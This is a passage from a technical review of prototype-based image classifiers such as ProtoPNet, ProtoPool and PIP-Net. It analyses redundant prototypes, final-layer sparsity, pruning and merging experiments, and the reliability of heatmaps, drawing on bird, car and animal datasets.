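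The woodpecker figure does not contain enough information for such a comparison because it shows the head prototype's weight for the red-bellied woodpecker, 1.180, but not for the red-cockaded woodpecker. If the missing weight were 0, the head prototype would account for 7.669 points of the 15.85-point lead. If it were still at its starting value of −0.5, the head prototype would account for 10.918 points.

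Contrasts can also mislead, because they describe only two classes at a time. Zhang, Tan and colleagues modelled all births in the United States in 2011 with twelve outcomes: survival and eleven causes of death. Relative to survival, the risk of every cause fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found the plot misleading and asked why the risk differed so little by cause. The researchers then shifted the curves so that each followed the average trend of its own class's probability. The new plot showed that the smallest babies were less likely to die from accidents, which the comparison with survival had hidden because their chance of survival was also lower. The same shift works for multiclass logistic regression, the mathematical form of ProtoPNet's final layer.

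### What a shortened list leaves out

The terms missing from the woodpecker figure add 32.736 − 16.929 = 15.807 points to the red-bellied woodpecker and 16.886 − 6.962 = 9.924 to the red-cockaded. The difference, 5.883 points, is 37% of the red-bellied's lead.

These 15.807 points may come from a few moderately large terms. If the red-bellied woodpecker's seven other prototypes supplied all the points, they would average 2.26 each. That is plausible given that the third term is 4.310, so the total does not show that tiny contributions had much influence.

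But many tiny contributions could together have had a large effect. Besides the twenty prototypes of the two woodpeckers, 1,980 others can enter the comparison. If each scored 1.0 and its weights for the two species differed by 0.008, always in the same direction, together they would shift the comparison by 15.84 points, nearly the whole lead. The smallest weight printed in the figure is about 130 times that difference.

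This calculation assumes that the differences have the same sign. If their signs were random and independent, the total would typically be only about 0.36 points, since random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms. Terms that are the same for all classes are also harmless, however large, because the softmax cancels them. In the earlier example, it cancelled nearly all of the −99.5 points that other species' prototypes contributed to a species' list. Whether a shortened list is adequate therefore depends on how large the omitted part of the contrast is compared with the lead. The number of omitted terms and their total within one logit can both exaggerate the problem.

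Shortening the list of contributions misleads readers more when near-copies have weights of opposite sign. A list of the largest positive contributions would include the wing prototype's 20.00 points but omit its near-copy's −12.15. The reader would credit the wing with 20 points, although the two prototypes together contribute 7.85.

### Exact sums and important features

The sum of the contributions is still exact when prototypes overlap. If the weights on two overlapping prototypes are 5 and −3, the network multiplies by those weights, and contributions of 20 and −12 correctly describe its arithmetic. But it is a mistake to read the 20 as the importance of the wing.

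Many sets of terms can add up to the same total, so an exact sum alone is a weak requirement. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) starts from an ordinary classifier, whose weights for a class form one vector, and splits that vector into several prototypes that add up to it exactly. For instance, the vector (6, 2) is the sum of (5, 0) and (1, 2), but also of (3, 1) and (3, 1). Both splits reproduce every logit but divide it differently among the prototypes, so such a method needs further rules for choosing them.

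A contribution also includes any amount that the prototype adds for every photograph. If a wing prototype contributes between 3.8 and 4.2 points for all birds, it hardly helps to tell species apart. Zhang, Martinelli and John describe a common measure of a term's importance in an additive model, which is how far the term deviates from its average across the training data. By that measure, the wing prototype would be nearly irrelevant, and a prototype whose contribution varied between 0 and 2 would matter more.

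Grouping prototypes removes the part of the ambiguity that comes from duplicates. The two exact copies together contribute 8.0 points under all three pairs of weights, which ranks the wing above the head. With the near-copies, the group's total changes from 8.00 to 7.85, while each separate contribution changes by about 12 points.

The data also determine the sum of a group's weights much more precisely than the individual weights. *Estimable group effects for strongly correlated variables in linear models* (2017) derives the variance of such combined effects for equally correlated predictors. Compared with no correlation, a correlation of 0.99 between two standardised predictors multiplies the variance of each weight by 50 but cuts the variance of their sum by about half.

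Grouping prototypes still requires someone to decide which ones belong together. Distance in the network's space is unreliable for this because it misses prototypes from different species that look alike, and would merge the few close pairs that Nauta and colleagues found to be complementary. Grouping also doesn't remove the softmax ambiguity. To resolve that, the reader also needs to compare classes.

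### Redundancy without density, and density without redundancy

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* describes a network, PixPNet, that can have redundant prototypes without a dense final layer. It replaces the final layer with a plain sum of each class's own similarity scores. For ProtoPNet's setup on the bird photographs, this reduces an explanation from 4,000 numbers (2,000 scores and 2,000 weights) to 10. Weight can no longer be divided between similar prototypes in different ways, and the explanation no longer needs to omit small terms. But two copies of a wing prototype with scores of 4.0 each would still rank below a head prototype with 5.0, even though the wing contributes 8.0 in total. During projection, PixPNet replaces exact duplicates with the next most similar patch, which prevents identical prototypes but can still leave near-copies.

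A dense layer without redundancy makes the list of contributions long rather than ambiguous. If all 2,000 prototypes respond to different features and their scores are nearly uncorrelated, the data can determine the contrasts between classes well, and no prototype shares its contribution with a copy. The harm from shortening the list depends on how much the omitted contributions cancel each other out.

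Redundant prototypes allow many more possible explanations when the final layer is also dense. Two exact copies can split their combined weight differently for each class, so a dense final layer with 200 classes leaves 200 separate splits undetermined. Near-copies leave almost as much freedom, so many different final layers can predict nearly equally well. Removing the duplicates would settle the splits but would not make the layer sparse. If half of the 2,000 prototypes were copies and were removed, a fully dense layer would still have 1,000 terms per species.

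Making the layer sparse without removing the duplicates can change the ranking of contributions without changing any prediction. If an L1 penalty covered the own-class weights as well, it could drop either wing copy and give the other a weight of 2. The list would then show one wing prototype with 8.0 points, above the head's 5.0, whereas the two separate wing copies had ranked below the head.

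## Measurements of redundancy and weight density in trained networks

Nauta and colleagues counted the duplicates in a ProtoPNet they had trained on CUB-200-2011. Their network had 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, and classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly. Ten prototypes form 45 pairs, so the 200 species have 9,000 same-class pairs. The two vectors were identical in 63 of these pairs and less than 0.15 apart in another 93. The researchers chose this threshold because prototypes this close tend to look alike.

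Identical pairs make up 0.70% of the 9,000 pairs and close pairs 1.03%, or 1.73% together. These shares understate how much of the network is superfluous. If every prototype had exactly one copy, half the network would be superfluous, but only 5 of the 45 pairs in each species (11%) would be identical. The 93 close pairs involve 164 prototypes, 8.2% of the network. Deleting one prototype from each identical or close pair would remove at most 156 prototypes, or 7.8%.

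### Testing whether close prototypes do the same job

Nauta and colleagues made five altered versions of each photograph to find out whether close prototypes respond to the same properties. They lowered the contrast by blending the photograph with its average grey level, and the saturation by blending it with a greyscale copy. They also shifted the hues, bent the shapes by displacing pixels along a sine wave, and smoothed the texture with a denoising filter. They tuned the alterations so that each moved the training photographs the same average distance in the network's space.

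Nauta and colleagues measured a property's importance to a prototype by how much the prototype's similarity score falls when a photograph loses that property. They compared the same patch before and after the change, then averaged the falls over all training photographs. They weighted each photograph by its original score, because altering a photograph that lacks the part hardly changes the score. For example, if a prototype's score starts at 4.0 and falls by 2.0 on one photograph, and starts at 1.0 and falls by 0.1 on another, the property's importance is (4.0 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 0.1) / 5.0 = 1.62, whereas a plain average would give 1.05.

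Each prototype has five importance values, and the distance between two prototypes' values measures how differently the prototypes react. This distance was small for most of the 93 close pairs, but about 0.7 for the few pairs that complement each other.

The test is better at finding differences than at proving that two prototypes are duplicates. A beak prototype and a tail prototype could have similar importance values because both depend mostly on shape, so the five values alone cannot identify duplicates. Such a coincidence is unlikely for the 93 pairs, which are also close in the network's space. Nauta and colleagues add that the alterations are not fully separate, since removing texture can also change shapes slightly.

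### Duplicates that a distance threshold misses

The 9,000 same-species pairs are only 0.45% of the 1,999,000 pairs that 2,000 prototypes can form. The rest pair prototypes of different species, and training pushes their vectors apart even when the features look alike. Rymarczyk and colleagues found such look-alike pairs by comparing how the prototypes respond to images instead of comparing the positions of their vectors.

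A threshold can also miss duplicates within a species. The network may place a neck in sunlight and a neck in shade more than 0.15 apart, although a reader would recognize both as necks. Some classes show more repetition when inspected by eye. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues show ten snowmobile prototypes, of which three depict skis and two depict the whole vehicle, so 4 of the 45 pairs (9%) are repeats. This class is an illustration from a different network, so the figure is not an estimate of the average.

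A small distance between two prototypes also does not guarantee equal scores. Suppose a patch coincides with one prototype and lies 0.15 from another. The squared distance to the second is 0.0225, which gives a similarity of about 3.8. This is well below both the 6.499 of the woodpecker's head and the maximum score, which the first prototype receives. The two scores become similar only for patches at some distance from both prototypes. The threshold of 0.15 is also specific to this network, because another network could spread the same features over a larger or smaller space.

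### ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared PIP-Net, ProtoPool, whose classes share a pool of prototypes, and ProtoPNet before and after pruning. The pruning deleted prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of classes. Such prototypes often show background.

The comparison used four datasets:

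- CUB-200-2011, with 200 bird species.
- Cars196, with 16,185 photographs of 196 car models.
- NICO, with 12,980 photographs of ten kinds of animal, which the researchers split so that training and test photographs have different backgrounds.
- AWA2, with 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Here the networks had to predict 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, and several can apply to one photograph.

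All the networks used a ResNet-50 and a 7 × 7 feature map. Schlinge and colleagues trained each one four times on different parts of the training data and averaged the results. They changed ProtoPNet's initial weights between a prototype and other classes from −0.5 to 0, because the final layer did not become sparse otherwise.

Four of their measures describe the size and density of a network.

- **Global size** is the number of prototypes with at least one non-zero weight. For ProtoPool it is the number of prototypes that the network assigns to a class.
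- **Local size** is the number of prototypes whose similarity score exceeds 10% of the highest score on the photograph, averaged over photographs.
- **Sparsity** is the percentage of final-layer weights between −0.001 and 0.001, which count as zero.
- **The negative-to-positive ratio** is the number of weights below −0.001 divided by the number above 0.001.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity (%) | Negative-to-positive ratio | Local size |
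|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 99.30 | 0.25 | 1,348 |
| Birds | ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1 | 99.10 | 0.19 | 1,262 |
| Birds | ProtoPool | 67.3 | 96.04 | 0.54 | 168 |
| Birds | PIP-Net | 74.0 | 99.31 | 0.00 | 68 |
| Cars | ProtoPNet | 82.6 | 99.35 | 0.10 | 1,198 |
| Cars | ProtoPNet, pruned | 81.8 | 98.78 | 0.15 | 1,080 |
| Cars | ProtoPool | 83.3 | 99.28 | 0.11 | 170 |
| Cars | PIP-Net | 85.8 | 99.51 | 0.00 | 69 |
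| NICO | ProtoPNet | 90.0 | 60.25 | 0.46 | 15.6 |
| NICO | ProtoPNet, pruned | 90.2 | 55.05 | 0.51 | 15.7 |
| NICO | ProtoPool | 89.9 | 89.55 | 0.04 | 3.4 |
| NICO | PIP-Net | 91.4 | 98.90 | 0.00 | 70.8 |
| AWA2 | ProtoPNet | 43.9 | 18.27 | 0.95 | 184 |
| AWA2 | ProtoPNet, pruned | 40.6 | 18.16 | 1.05 | 186 |
| AWA2 | ProtoPool | 46.3 | 96.43 | 0.24 | 88 |
| AWA2 | PIP-Net | 62.4 | 98.68 | 0.00 | 70 |

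The global sizes on three of the datasets were:

| Network | Birds | Cars | AWA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 1,960 | 490 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 1,892 | 1,786 | 468 |
| ProtoPool | 205 | 201 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 858 | 514 | 206 |

ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5 to 10 points less accurate on birds and cars than in their original publications. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter prototype vectors and to their correction for unequal class sizes. They accept the lower accuracy because they wanted to know whether the interpretable properties survive imperfect training.

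### A final layer that is sparse on birds and dense elsewhere

ProtoPNet's final layer had a sparsity of 99.30% on the bird photographs, which leaves 2,800 of the 400,000 weights, or 14 per species. Ten of these would normally connect the species to its own prototypes, and about four would connect it to prototypes of other species. The ratio of negative to positive weights was 0.25, or roughly 560 negative and 2,240 positive weights.

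The same design was much denser on datasets with fewer classes. On NICO, it kept about 20 of 50 weights per class non-zero, although only five prototypes belong to each class. On AWA2, it kept about 400 of 490 per attribute. A penalty of fixed strength could cause this. The cross-entropy slope for a weight is an average over all training photographs, and a given class appears in about one in ten of them on NICO but only one in 200 on the birds. The slope is therefore smaller on the birds, and the penalty more easily outweighs it. This explanation is untested, because Schlinge and colleagues did not vary the number of classes alone, and AWA2 also required a different cost function.

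Density can also differ greatly between two versions of ProtoPNet trained on the same birds. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) measured a sparsity of 99.36% and a ratio of 0.16 on photographs cropped to the bird, but 83.77% and 0.82 on uncropped ones. These sparsities correspond to about 13 and 325 non-zero weights per species. Cropping may not be the cause, since they tuned the training settings separately for the uncropped photographs. ProtoPool's sparsity was instead higher on uncropped photographs, at 99.45% compared with 97.41% on cropped ones.

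Two networks can make the same predictions but differ in both sparsity and negative-to-positive ratio. ProtoPNet's usual starting weights of 1 and −0.5 have a sparsity of 0% and a ratio of 199 (398,000 to 2,000). Weights of 1.5 and 0 have a sparsity of 99.5% and a ratio of 0. The softmax produces the same probabilities from both sets of weights, as the previous section showed. Schlinge and colleagues could not reach a sparse layer from −0.5, possibly because training stopped before the L1 penalty had removed the amount common to the weights.

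The threshold of 0.001 adds further uncertainty because nearly 2,000 weights per species count as zero, and sparsity does not measure whether their contributions cancel out or add up.

### What local size and pruning show

Local size, the number of prototypes active on an image, gives a very different impression from sparsity. On average, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were active on a bird photograph, which Schlinge and colleagues see as a sign of a complex decision process. But local size ignores the final layer, where each species has about 14 non-zero weights. Most active prototypes therefore contribute nothing to the predicted species' logit and affect only the logits of other species.

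The 10% threshold is also generous. If the best match scores 6.5, any prototype scoring above 0.65 counts as active. By the similarity formula, a score of 0.65 corresponds to a squared distance of about 1.1, more than 700 times that of the best match.

PIP-Net's local size stayed between 68 and 71 on all four datasets, whether the task had ten classes or 200. This suggests that local size depends more on how PIP-Net computes its scores than on what a decision requires. These values are also far above the 10 that Kumar reports for one version of PIP-Net, so local sizes from different evaluations cannot be compared directly.

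Pruning removed only 5% of the bird prototypes, 9% of the car prototypes and 5% of the AWA2 prototypes. Accuracy on birds fell by 1.1 points, which Schlinge and colleagues interpret as evidence that the deleted prototypes still mattered. This evidence is weak, because the standard deviation over the four runs was 1.3 points before pruning and 1.8 after, and accuracy on NICO rose slightly.

The researchers also found it counterintuitive that sparsity often fell after pruning. On the cars, the number of non-zero weights rose from about 2,500 to about 4,300. Deleting prototypes cannot add non-zero weights, so the remaining weights must have changed too. The comparison therefore reflects both the deletion and the refitting of the final layer.

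### Distance and location among the five strongest matches

To measure how much prototypes differ, Schlinge and colleagues used only the five prototypes with the highest similarity scores on each photograph, because users typically see only a few. Their measure of distance within a class is the average of

1 − (p · q) / (‖p‖ × ‖q‖)

over pairs of prototypes p and q. This is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones. The prototypes of a class are here all those that reached the top five on any of its test photographs, whichever class they belonged to in training.

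Cosine distance does not depend on vector length, but ProtoPNet's similarity score does. For example, the two-dimensional prototypes (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) have a cosine distance of 0 but a squared distance of 0.72. A patch that matches one of them exactly scores only 0.87 on the other. Distinct prototypes can therefore look like duplicates when compared by cosine distance.

Two other measures compare locations. One counts the steps between the cells of the feature map where two prototypes match best. If one peaks in row 2, column 3 and the other in row 4, column 6, they are 2 + 3 = 5 steps apart. The other measure scales each similarity map to run from 0 to 1, keeps the cells above 0.5, and computes

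1 − (cells that both maps keep) / (cells that at least one map keeps)

so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means none.

ProtoPNet did poorly on distance and location, and pruning hardly changed this. ProtoPool's prototypes were even closer together, except that its classes were slightly further apart on NICO. PIP-Net separated its locations almost perfectly. Schlinge and colleagues scaled the axes of their charts of these results to fixed limits or to the highest value among the networks, so the charts show how the networks rank but not how many duplicates they have.

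PIP-Net's result follows partly from its design, which applies a softmax across prototypes at each patch, so two prototypes can hardly both match the same patch strongly. Two prototypes could still match different parts of the same wing and show a reader the same kind of feather.

Using only the top five prototypes can also increase the measured redundancy. If a photograph strongly matches a head prototype, copies of that prototype score just as highly and enter the top five with it. Three head copies among a species' ten prototypes would then fill three of the five places, raising their share from 30% to 60%. The measures therefore describe repetition in a shortened explanation, not in the whole network.

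### Correlation, part labels and removal

The correlation between two prototypes' scores over many images measures how similarly they respond, rather than how close their vectors are. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) uses this method in language models to group neurons whose activations rise and fall together across words. It would also detect near-copies in a prototype network, whatever the scale of the latent space.

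But prototypes for different parts correlate too, because heads and wings occur on the same birds. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a head prototype and a wing prototype of one class each score 4.0 on photographs of that class and 0.5 on all others. If the scores also vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their correlation is 0.92. With 200 classes it would be 0.40. Using photographs of only one species removes this effect, but with 30 photographs, unrelated scores would often have correlations of up to about 0.35 in either direction.

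If experts have labelled the parts of an image, researchers can count how many prototypes share a label. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) does this for mammograms, with 132 categories of abnormality. Its uniqueness score is the number of categories found divided by the number of prototypes that match an abnormality. A ProtoPNet with 400 prototypes scored 0.13, or about one category for every eight matching prototypes, while PIP-Net scored 0.53.

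These labels are approximate because each prototype receives the most common category among its ten best matches. For ProtoPNet, on average only 37% of these matches agreed on the broad type of abnormality, so two prototypes with the same label may respond to different things. However, the measure misses duplicate prototypes for anything other than abnormalities. For example, a second ProtoPNet, trained on a different collection of mammograms, learned several prototypes for the chest muscle. The network with a uniqueness of 0.13 used 398 of its 400 prototypes on an average mammogram, with 314 contributing positively and 84 negatively.

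Researchers can test whether a network needs a prototype by removing it and measuring the loss of accuracy. As with the two wing copies in the previous section, the result depends on whether they refit the final layer. If they do, each copy appears unnecessary when tested alone, but deleting both would leave no prototype for the wing. A prototype without a copy may also be unnecessary because it shows background.

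Accuracy is also a coarse measure of a single prototype's effect. Schlinge and colleagues set aside 30% of the bird photographs, about 3,500, for testing. At 70% accuracy, the random choice of test photographs alone gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Deleting one of 2,000 prototypes would probably change accuracy by less than that. Even comparing predictions photograph by photograph before and after the deletion would detect an effect only if some predictions changed.

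### Why overlapping heatmaps are weak evidence

Readers notice duplicates most easily when several prototypes highlight the same region. Zhu and colleagues found that the boxes of three prototypes per species overlapped by 94%, as much as two boxes of the same size do when one is shifted sideways by only 3% of its width.

*Diverse by Design* (2026) compares each prototype's heatmap with outlines of object parts. It assigns the prototype to a part if the heatmap covers more than a threshold fraction of the part's area. In an example from a ProtoPNet trained on the face dataset FaceForensics++, two prototypes fall on the cheek and eight on the background. Measuring overlap as a fraction of the part's area prevents small parts from being neglected, but a prototype whose heatmap covers the whole face would be assigned to every part of it.

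Both measures assume that a heatmap marks the pixels that produced the similarity score. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They blacked out up to 2% of the image, starting with the pixels the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded how much of the score remained. If the heatmap is good, the score drops quickly.

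For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, an average of 71% of the score remained on test photographs of birds when the researchers used the usual enlarged similarity map, compared with 93% for a random heatmap. With Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces the score back through the network's layers to the pixels, 61% remained. The usual method did worst for ProtoTree, a network that passes each image through a decision tree of prototypes. There, 95% of the score remained, hardly better than the 98% for random pixels.

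Misplaced heatmaps can make a network appear to rely on the background. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a prototype as irrelevant if less than 5% of its highlighted patch fell on the bird. In the same ProtoTree, 35.4% of prototypes were irrelevant with enlarged similarity maps, but only 0.5% were with PRP. The difference was much smaller for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, where switching from enlarged maps to PRP lowered the share from 2.1% to 1.4% with a ResNet-50 and from 15.4% to 10.0% with a VGG-19.

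Two prototypes whose heatmaps both highlight the same branch may therefore respond to different parts of the bird, and a count based on overlap would wrongly treat them as duplicates. The count can also miss near-copies whose strongest matches fall in different cells. Even perfectly placed heatmaps would not show whether two prototypes are redundant, because one can respond to a region's colour and the other to its shape.

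PRP does not fully solve the problem. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* tests heatmaps in the opposite direction, starting from random noise and restoring the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest. A heatmap scores higher when the prototype's similarity recovers sooner. With a shortened ResNet-18, PRP scored 0.95 and the enlarged similarity map 0.88, but with a shortened ResNet-50, PRP scored 0.34 and the similarity map 0.42. The better heatmap thus depends on the network and the test.

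### How many numbers an explanation contains

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* criticises the size of these explanations, which it measures by counting similarity scores and weights. With P prototypes and C classes, the evidence for a class consists of 2P/C numbers, a score and a weight for each of the class's own prototypes. Including the evidence against the class raises the count to 2P. For ProtoPNet on the birds, these formulas give 20 and 4,000. The counts for a ProtoPool with 202 prototypes are 20 and 404. ProtoPShare, which merges the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet, uses 1,200 numbers for 600 prototypes, with or without the evidence against the class.

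These counts describe the architecture, not the learned weights. In the sparse bird network of Schlinge and colleagues, about 14 weights per species differed noticeably from zero, so the explanation would contain about 28 numbers instead of 4,000. It would contain about 650 numbers for the uncropped network of Meinert and colleagues, and about 800 for an attribute in AWA2. The criticism fits these denser networks much better than the sparse one.

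PixPNet's plain sum uses only ten numbers per species, regardless of how training turns out. But the sum has no learned weights, and the most localised versions of PixPNet lose much of the network's depth. PixPNet's accuracy on uncropped birds ranged from 75.3% to 81.8%, against a published 80.2% for ProtoPNet on cropped birds. The comparison is not entirely fair to PixPNet, because its developers tuned it on separate validation data, while they found that ProtoPNet's original code lets test accuracy influence training.

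## Experiments with pruning, merging and sharing prototypes

The simplest way to shorten an explanation is to delete prototypes. Chen and colleagues prune ProtoPNet by deleting prototypes that probably show background. For each prototype, they count how many of the nearest training patches come from the prototype's own class, and delete the prototype if the count is below a threshold.

In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the pruning rule on a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone, using cropped bird photographs. With six nearest patches and a threshold of three, the rule deleted 666 prototypes. If the network had the usual ten prototypes per species, this removed a third of them and left an average of between six and seven per species.

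Deleting prototypes reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 74.4%, but refitting the final layer brought it back to 78.0%. The remaining prototypes therefore contained nearly all the information needed for classification. The temporary loss could have occurred even if the deleted prototypes recognised nothing useful. Every similarity score is positive, so the logit of a species that loses six prototypes drops relative to that of a species that loses only two, even if all eight showed background. Refitting can correct these shifts in the logits.

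The rule does nothing about duplicates of a real part. Two exact copies of a head prototype have the same nearest patches, so the rule keeps both or deletes both. If the head is distinctive, those patches come from the right species and both copies stay.

The rule can also delete prototypes that show a real part. If several species have a similar eye or belly, the nearest patches to a prototype of that part come from all of them, as they do for a prototype of sky. Rymarczyk and colleagues inspected the prototypes that ProtoPNet's pruning had removed and judged that around 30% showed a significant part of the bird or car. They argue that removing them harms accuracy. The recovery that Wang and colleagues measured suggests that refitting restores most of the lost accuracy, but the deleted part no longer appears in any explanation.

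The share of prototypes the rule removes varies greatly between networks. Rymarczyk and colleagues could not remove more than 30% with it, even using stricter thresholds, and Schlinge and colleagues removed only 5% of the bird prototypes.

### Merging prototypes that respond alike

ProtoPShare, the method that Rymarczyk and colleagues proposed instead, merges prototypes so that several species can use the same one. It starts from a trained ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and compares them by their scores on the training photographs. For prototypes p and q,

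similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (sₓ(p) − sₓ(q))²

where x runs over the training photographs and sₓ(p) is the score of p on photograph x. For example, if p scores 4.0, 0.5 and 3.0 on three photographs and q scores 3.8, 0.6 and 3.1, the squared differences add up to 0.06 and the similarity is 16.7. A prototype that scores 1.0, 3.5 and 0.4 has a similarity to p of only 0.04. The positions of the vectors do not enter the formula, so it can pair prototypes that look alike but lie far apart in the network's space.

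In each round, ProtoPShare merges a fixed percentage of the most similar prototypes. For each pair, it deletes one prototype, adds the deleted prototype's final-layer weights to those of the other, and lets the class that lost its prototype use the remaining one. It refits the final layer for 25 iterations before the next round. Merging 5% per round gave better accuracy than 10% or 15%, probably because refitting can correct small changes more easily.

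Adding the weights works best when the final layer is sparse. Suppose 18 prototypes belong to 18 different species, and each has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.05 for every other species. The merged prototype then has a weight of 1 − 17 × 0.05 = 0.15 for each of those species. After a merge, small residual weights that hardly mattered before can cancel most of a prototype's effect until refitting restores it.

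Rymarczyk and colleagues show an example in which 18 prototypes from 17 species, all depicting a belly brighter than the wings, were merged into one. This shortened the model's total list by 17 entries, but each species still has the belly prototype in its own list, so only the species that had contributed two of the 18 has one entry fewer. Merging between species therefore shortens the total list much more than the explanation of one decision. Merging within a species shortens both, and because the weights are added, it also combines credit that had been split between copies.

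### What the controls say about merging

With a ResNet-34, merging prototypes until 400 remained gave higher accuracy on the bird dataset than training with 400, whether or not the species shared them from the start. The table also includes results for three other feature extractors and two other ways of training after each merge.

| Feature extractor and final number of prototypes | ProtoPNet trained at that size (%) | Shared from the start (%) | Merged, final layer refitted (%) | Merged, prototypes and final layer refitted (%) | Merged, whole network refitted (%) |
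|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 400 | 72.6 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 65.9 | 63.6 |
| ResNet-152, 1,000 | 71.5 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 68.2 |
| DenseNet-121, 1,000 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 74.7 | 68.4 | 66.1 |
| DenseNet-161, 600 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 65.3 |

Merging gave the best results in all four cases, but only when everything except the final layer stayed fixed. Refitting the whole network lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points. The large advantage with DenseNet-121 is probably misleading. A ProtoPNet with 1,000 prototypes reached 71.5% with ResNet-152, so the 46.2% with DenseNet-121 looks more like the result of a failed training run than of too few prototypes. With the two ResNets, the advantage is about two points.

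Merging also lowers accuracy, though the table does not show this. Chen and colleagues reported 79.2% accuracy for a ResNet-34 with ten prototypes per species, 4.5 points more than the merged network.

To test whether the similarity measure matters, Rymarczyk and colleagues also merged prototypes by the distance between their vectors, and at random. Merging by distance did about as well as the score-based measure in the early rounds but lost accuracy faster later. Random merging worked surprisingly well, even after removing half the prototypes. A random merge can replace one species' head prototype with a tail prototype from another species, so stable accuracy after refitting is poor evidence that the merged prototypes were duplicates. The score-based measure has a clear advantage only when few prototypes remain.

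To test the meaning of the prototypes more directly, the researchers took the five highest-scoring parts of each test photograph and measured the share of matching prototypes that belonged to the correct species. This share rose steadily with score-based merging. Some increase is automatic, since a prototype shared by 17 species is more likely to belong to the correct one. But the share did not rise steadily with the other pruning methods, so the choice of which pairs to merge must have contributed.

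The researchers also asked 57 people to compare the pairs that the two measures ranked as most similar. Each person answered five questions about which of two sets of image parts had the more consistent meaning. Of the 285 answers, 195 (68%) favoured the score-based pair and 61 (21%) the pair with the closest vectors, while 29 (10%) were undecided. The questionnaire had four versions, so the answers cover at most 20 different comparisons. They also concern only the most similar pairs, whereas reducing 2,000 prototypes to 400 involves many pairs that are less similar.

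Like correlation, the score-based measure does not account for where in the photograph a prototype matches, so ProtoPShare could merge a head prototype and a wing prototype of the same species.

### A theorem that covers only close prototypes

Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove a limit on how much merging can change the logits. It resembles the projection theorem of Chen and colleagues, but it counts only the prototypes that a merge replaces. If r(k) prototypes of class k are replaced, the correct class c loses at most

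r(c) × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and any other class k gains at most r(k) times the same logarithm, where δ is again a number between 0 and 1. The logarithm lies between 0.69 and 0.81. If no species loses more than three prototypes, a lead of 4.9 points is always enough to keep the prediction. Going from 2,000 prototypes to 400 replaces eight per species on average. If every species lost exactly eight, the required lead would be between 11 and 13 points.

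Like the projection theorem, this one assumes weights of exactly 1 and 0. A trained ProtoPNet does not have such weights, and ProtoPShare changes them further by adding and refitting them.

The theorem also requires the two merged prototypes to be close together. The distance between them must be less than about 41% of the distance from the old prototype to its best-matching patch for the correct class, and less than about 20% for other classes. If that patch lies 0.1 from an old prototype of the correct class, the replacement must lie within about 0.04 of the old prototype. But ProtoPShare compares scores rather than distances so that it can merge prototypes that lie far apart, and the theorem does not cover those merges.

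### Drawing on a common pool

ProtoPShare must train 2,000 prototypes before it can merge them. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, which avoids this by using a pool of only 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species. Each species has ten slots, and training determines which prototype fills each slot.

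A slot begins as a nearly even mixture, with a share of about 0.005 for every prototype in the pool. Its score is the average of all the prototypes' scores, weighted by these shares. A function called the Gumbel-softmax then gradually concentrates the mixture on one prototype:

share(i) = e^((q(i) + η(i)) / τ) / Σₘ e^((q(m) + η(m)) / τ)

Here q(i) is a learned value for prototype i, η(i) is random noise, and τ is a temperature that falls during training. If a pool has only two prototypes and their values, including noise, differ by 1, their shares are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 99.995% and 0.005% at 0.1. The function is smooth at both temperatures, so gradient descent can adjust the assignment together with the prototypes. For testing, shares above 0.5 become 1 and all others become 0.

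Without a further constraint, one prototype could fill several slots of the same species. ProtoPool therefore adds a cost for every pair of slots i and j within a class:

(qᵢ · qⱼ) / (‖qᵢ‖ × ‖qⱼ‖)

where qᵢ lists the shares of slot i. The cost is 1 if both slots use prototype 7, and 0 if one uses prototype 7 and the other prototype 8. It is also 0 if prototypes 7 and 8 show the same wing, because the formula compares the assignments and not the prototypes themselves. It thus prevents a species from using one prototype twice but allows near-copies. The small pool discourages copies, since each one takes the place of another feature, but Schlinge and colleagues still found ProtoPool's prototypes closer together than ProtoPNet's in most of their comparisons.

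With a ResNet-34, ProtoPool classified 80.3% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 79.5% for ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes and 74.7% for ProtoPShare with 400. The results table also lists 82.7% for TesNet, which used the same feature extractor and 2,000 prototypes that training keeps orthogonal. The accompanying text nevertheless ranks ProtoPool first on the birds, ahead of networks with many more prototypes. ProtoPool reached 85.5% with a ResNet-50, but that network had been pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, instead of ImageNet.

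These results do not isolate the effect of sharing, because ProtoPool also changes the similarity score, which could improve accuracy on its own. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity over all patches from its highest similarity. In one example, a striped wing has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so the score is 5.58. A prototype that matches every patch equally well scores zero, which makes uniform background less useful to the network. ProtoPool's advantage over ProtoPNet also did not hold in the comparison by Schlinge and colleagues, where ProtoPool was about three points less accurate on birds.

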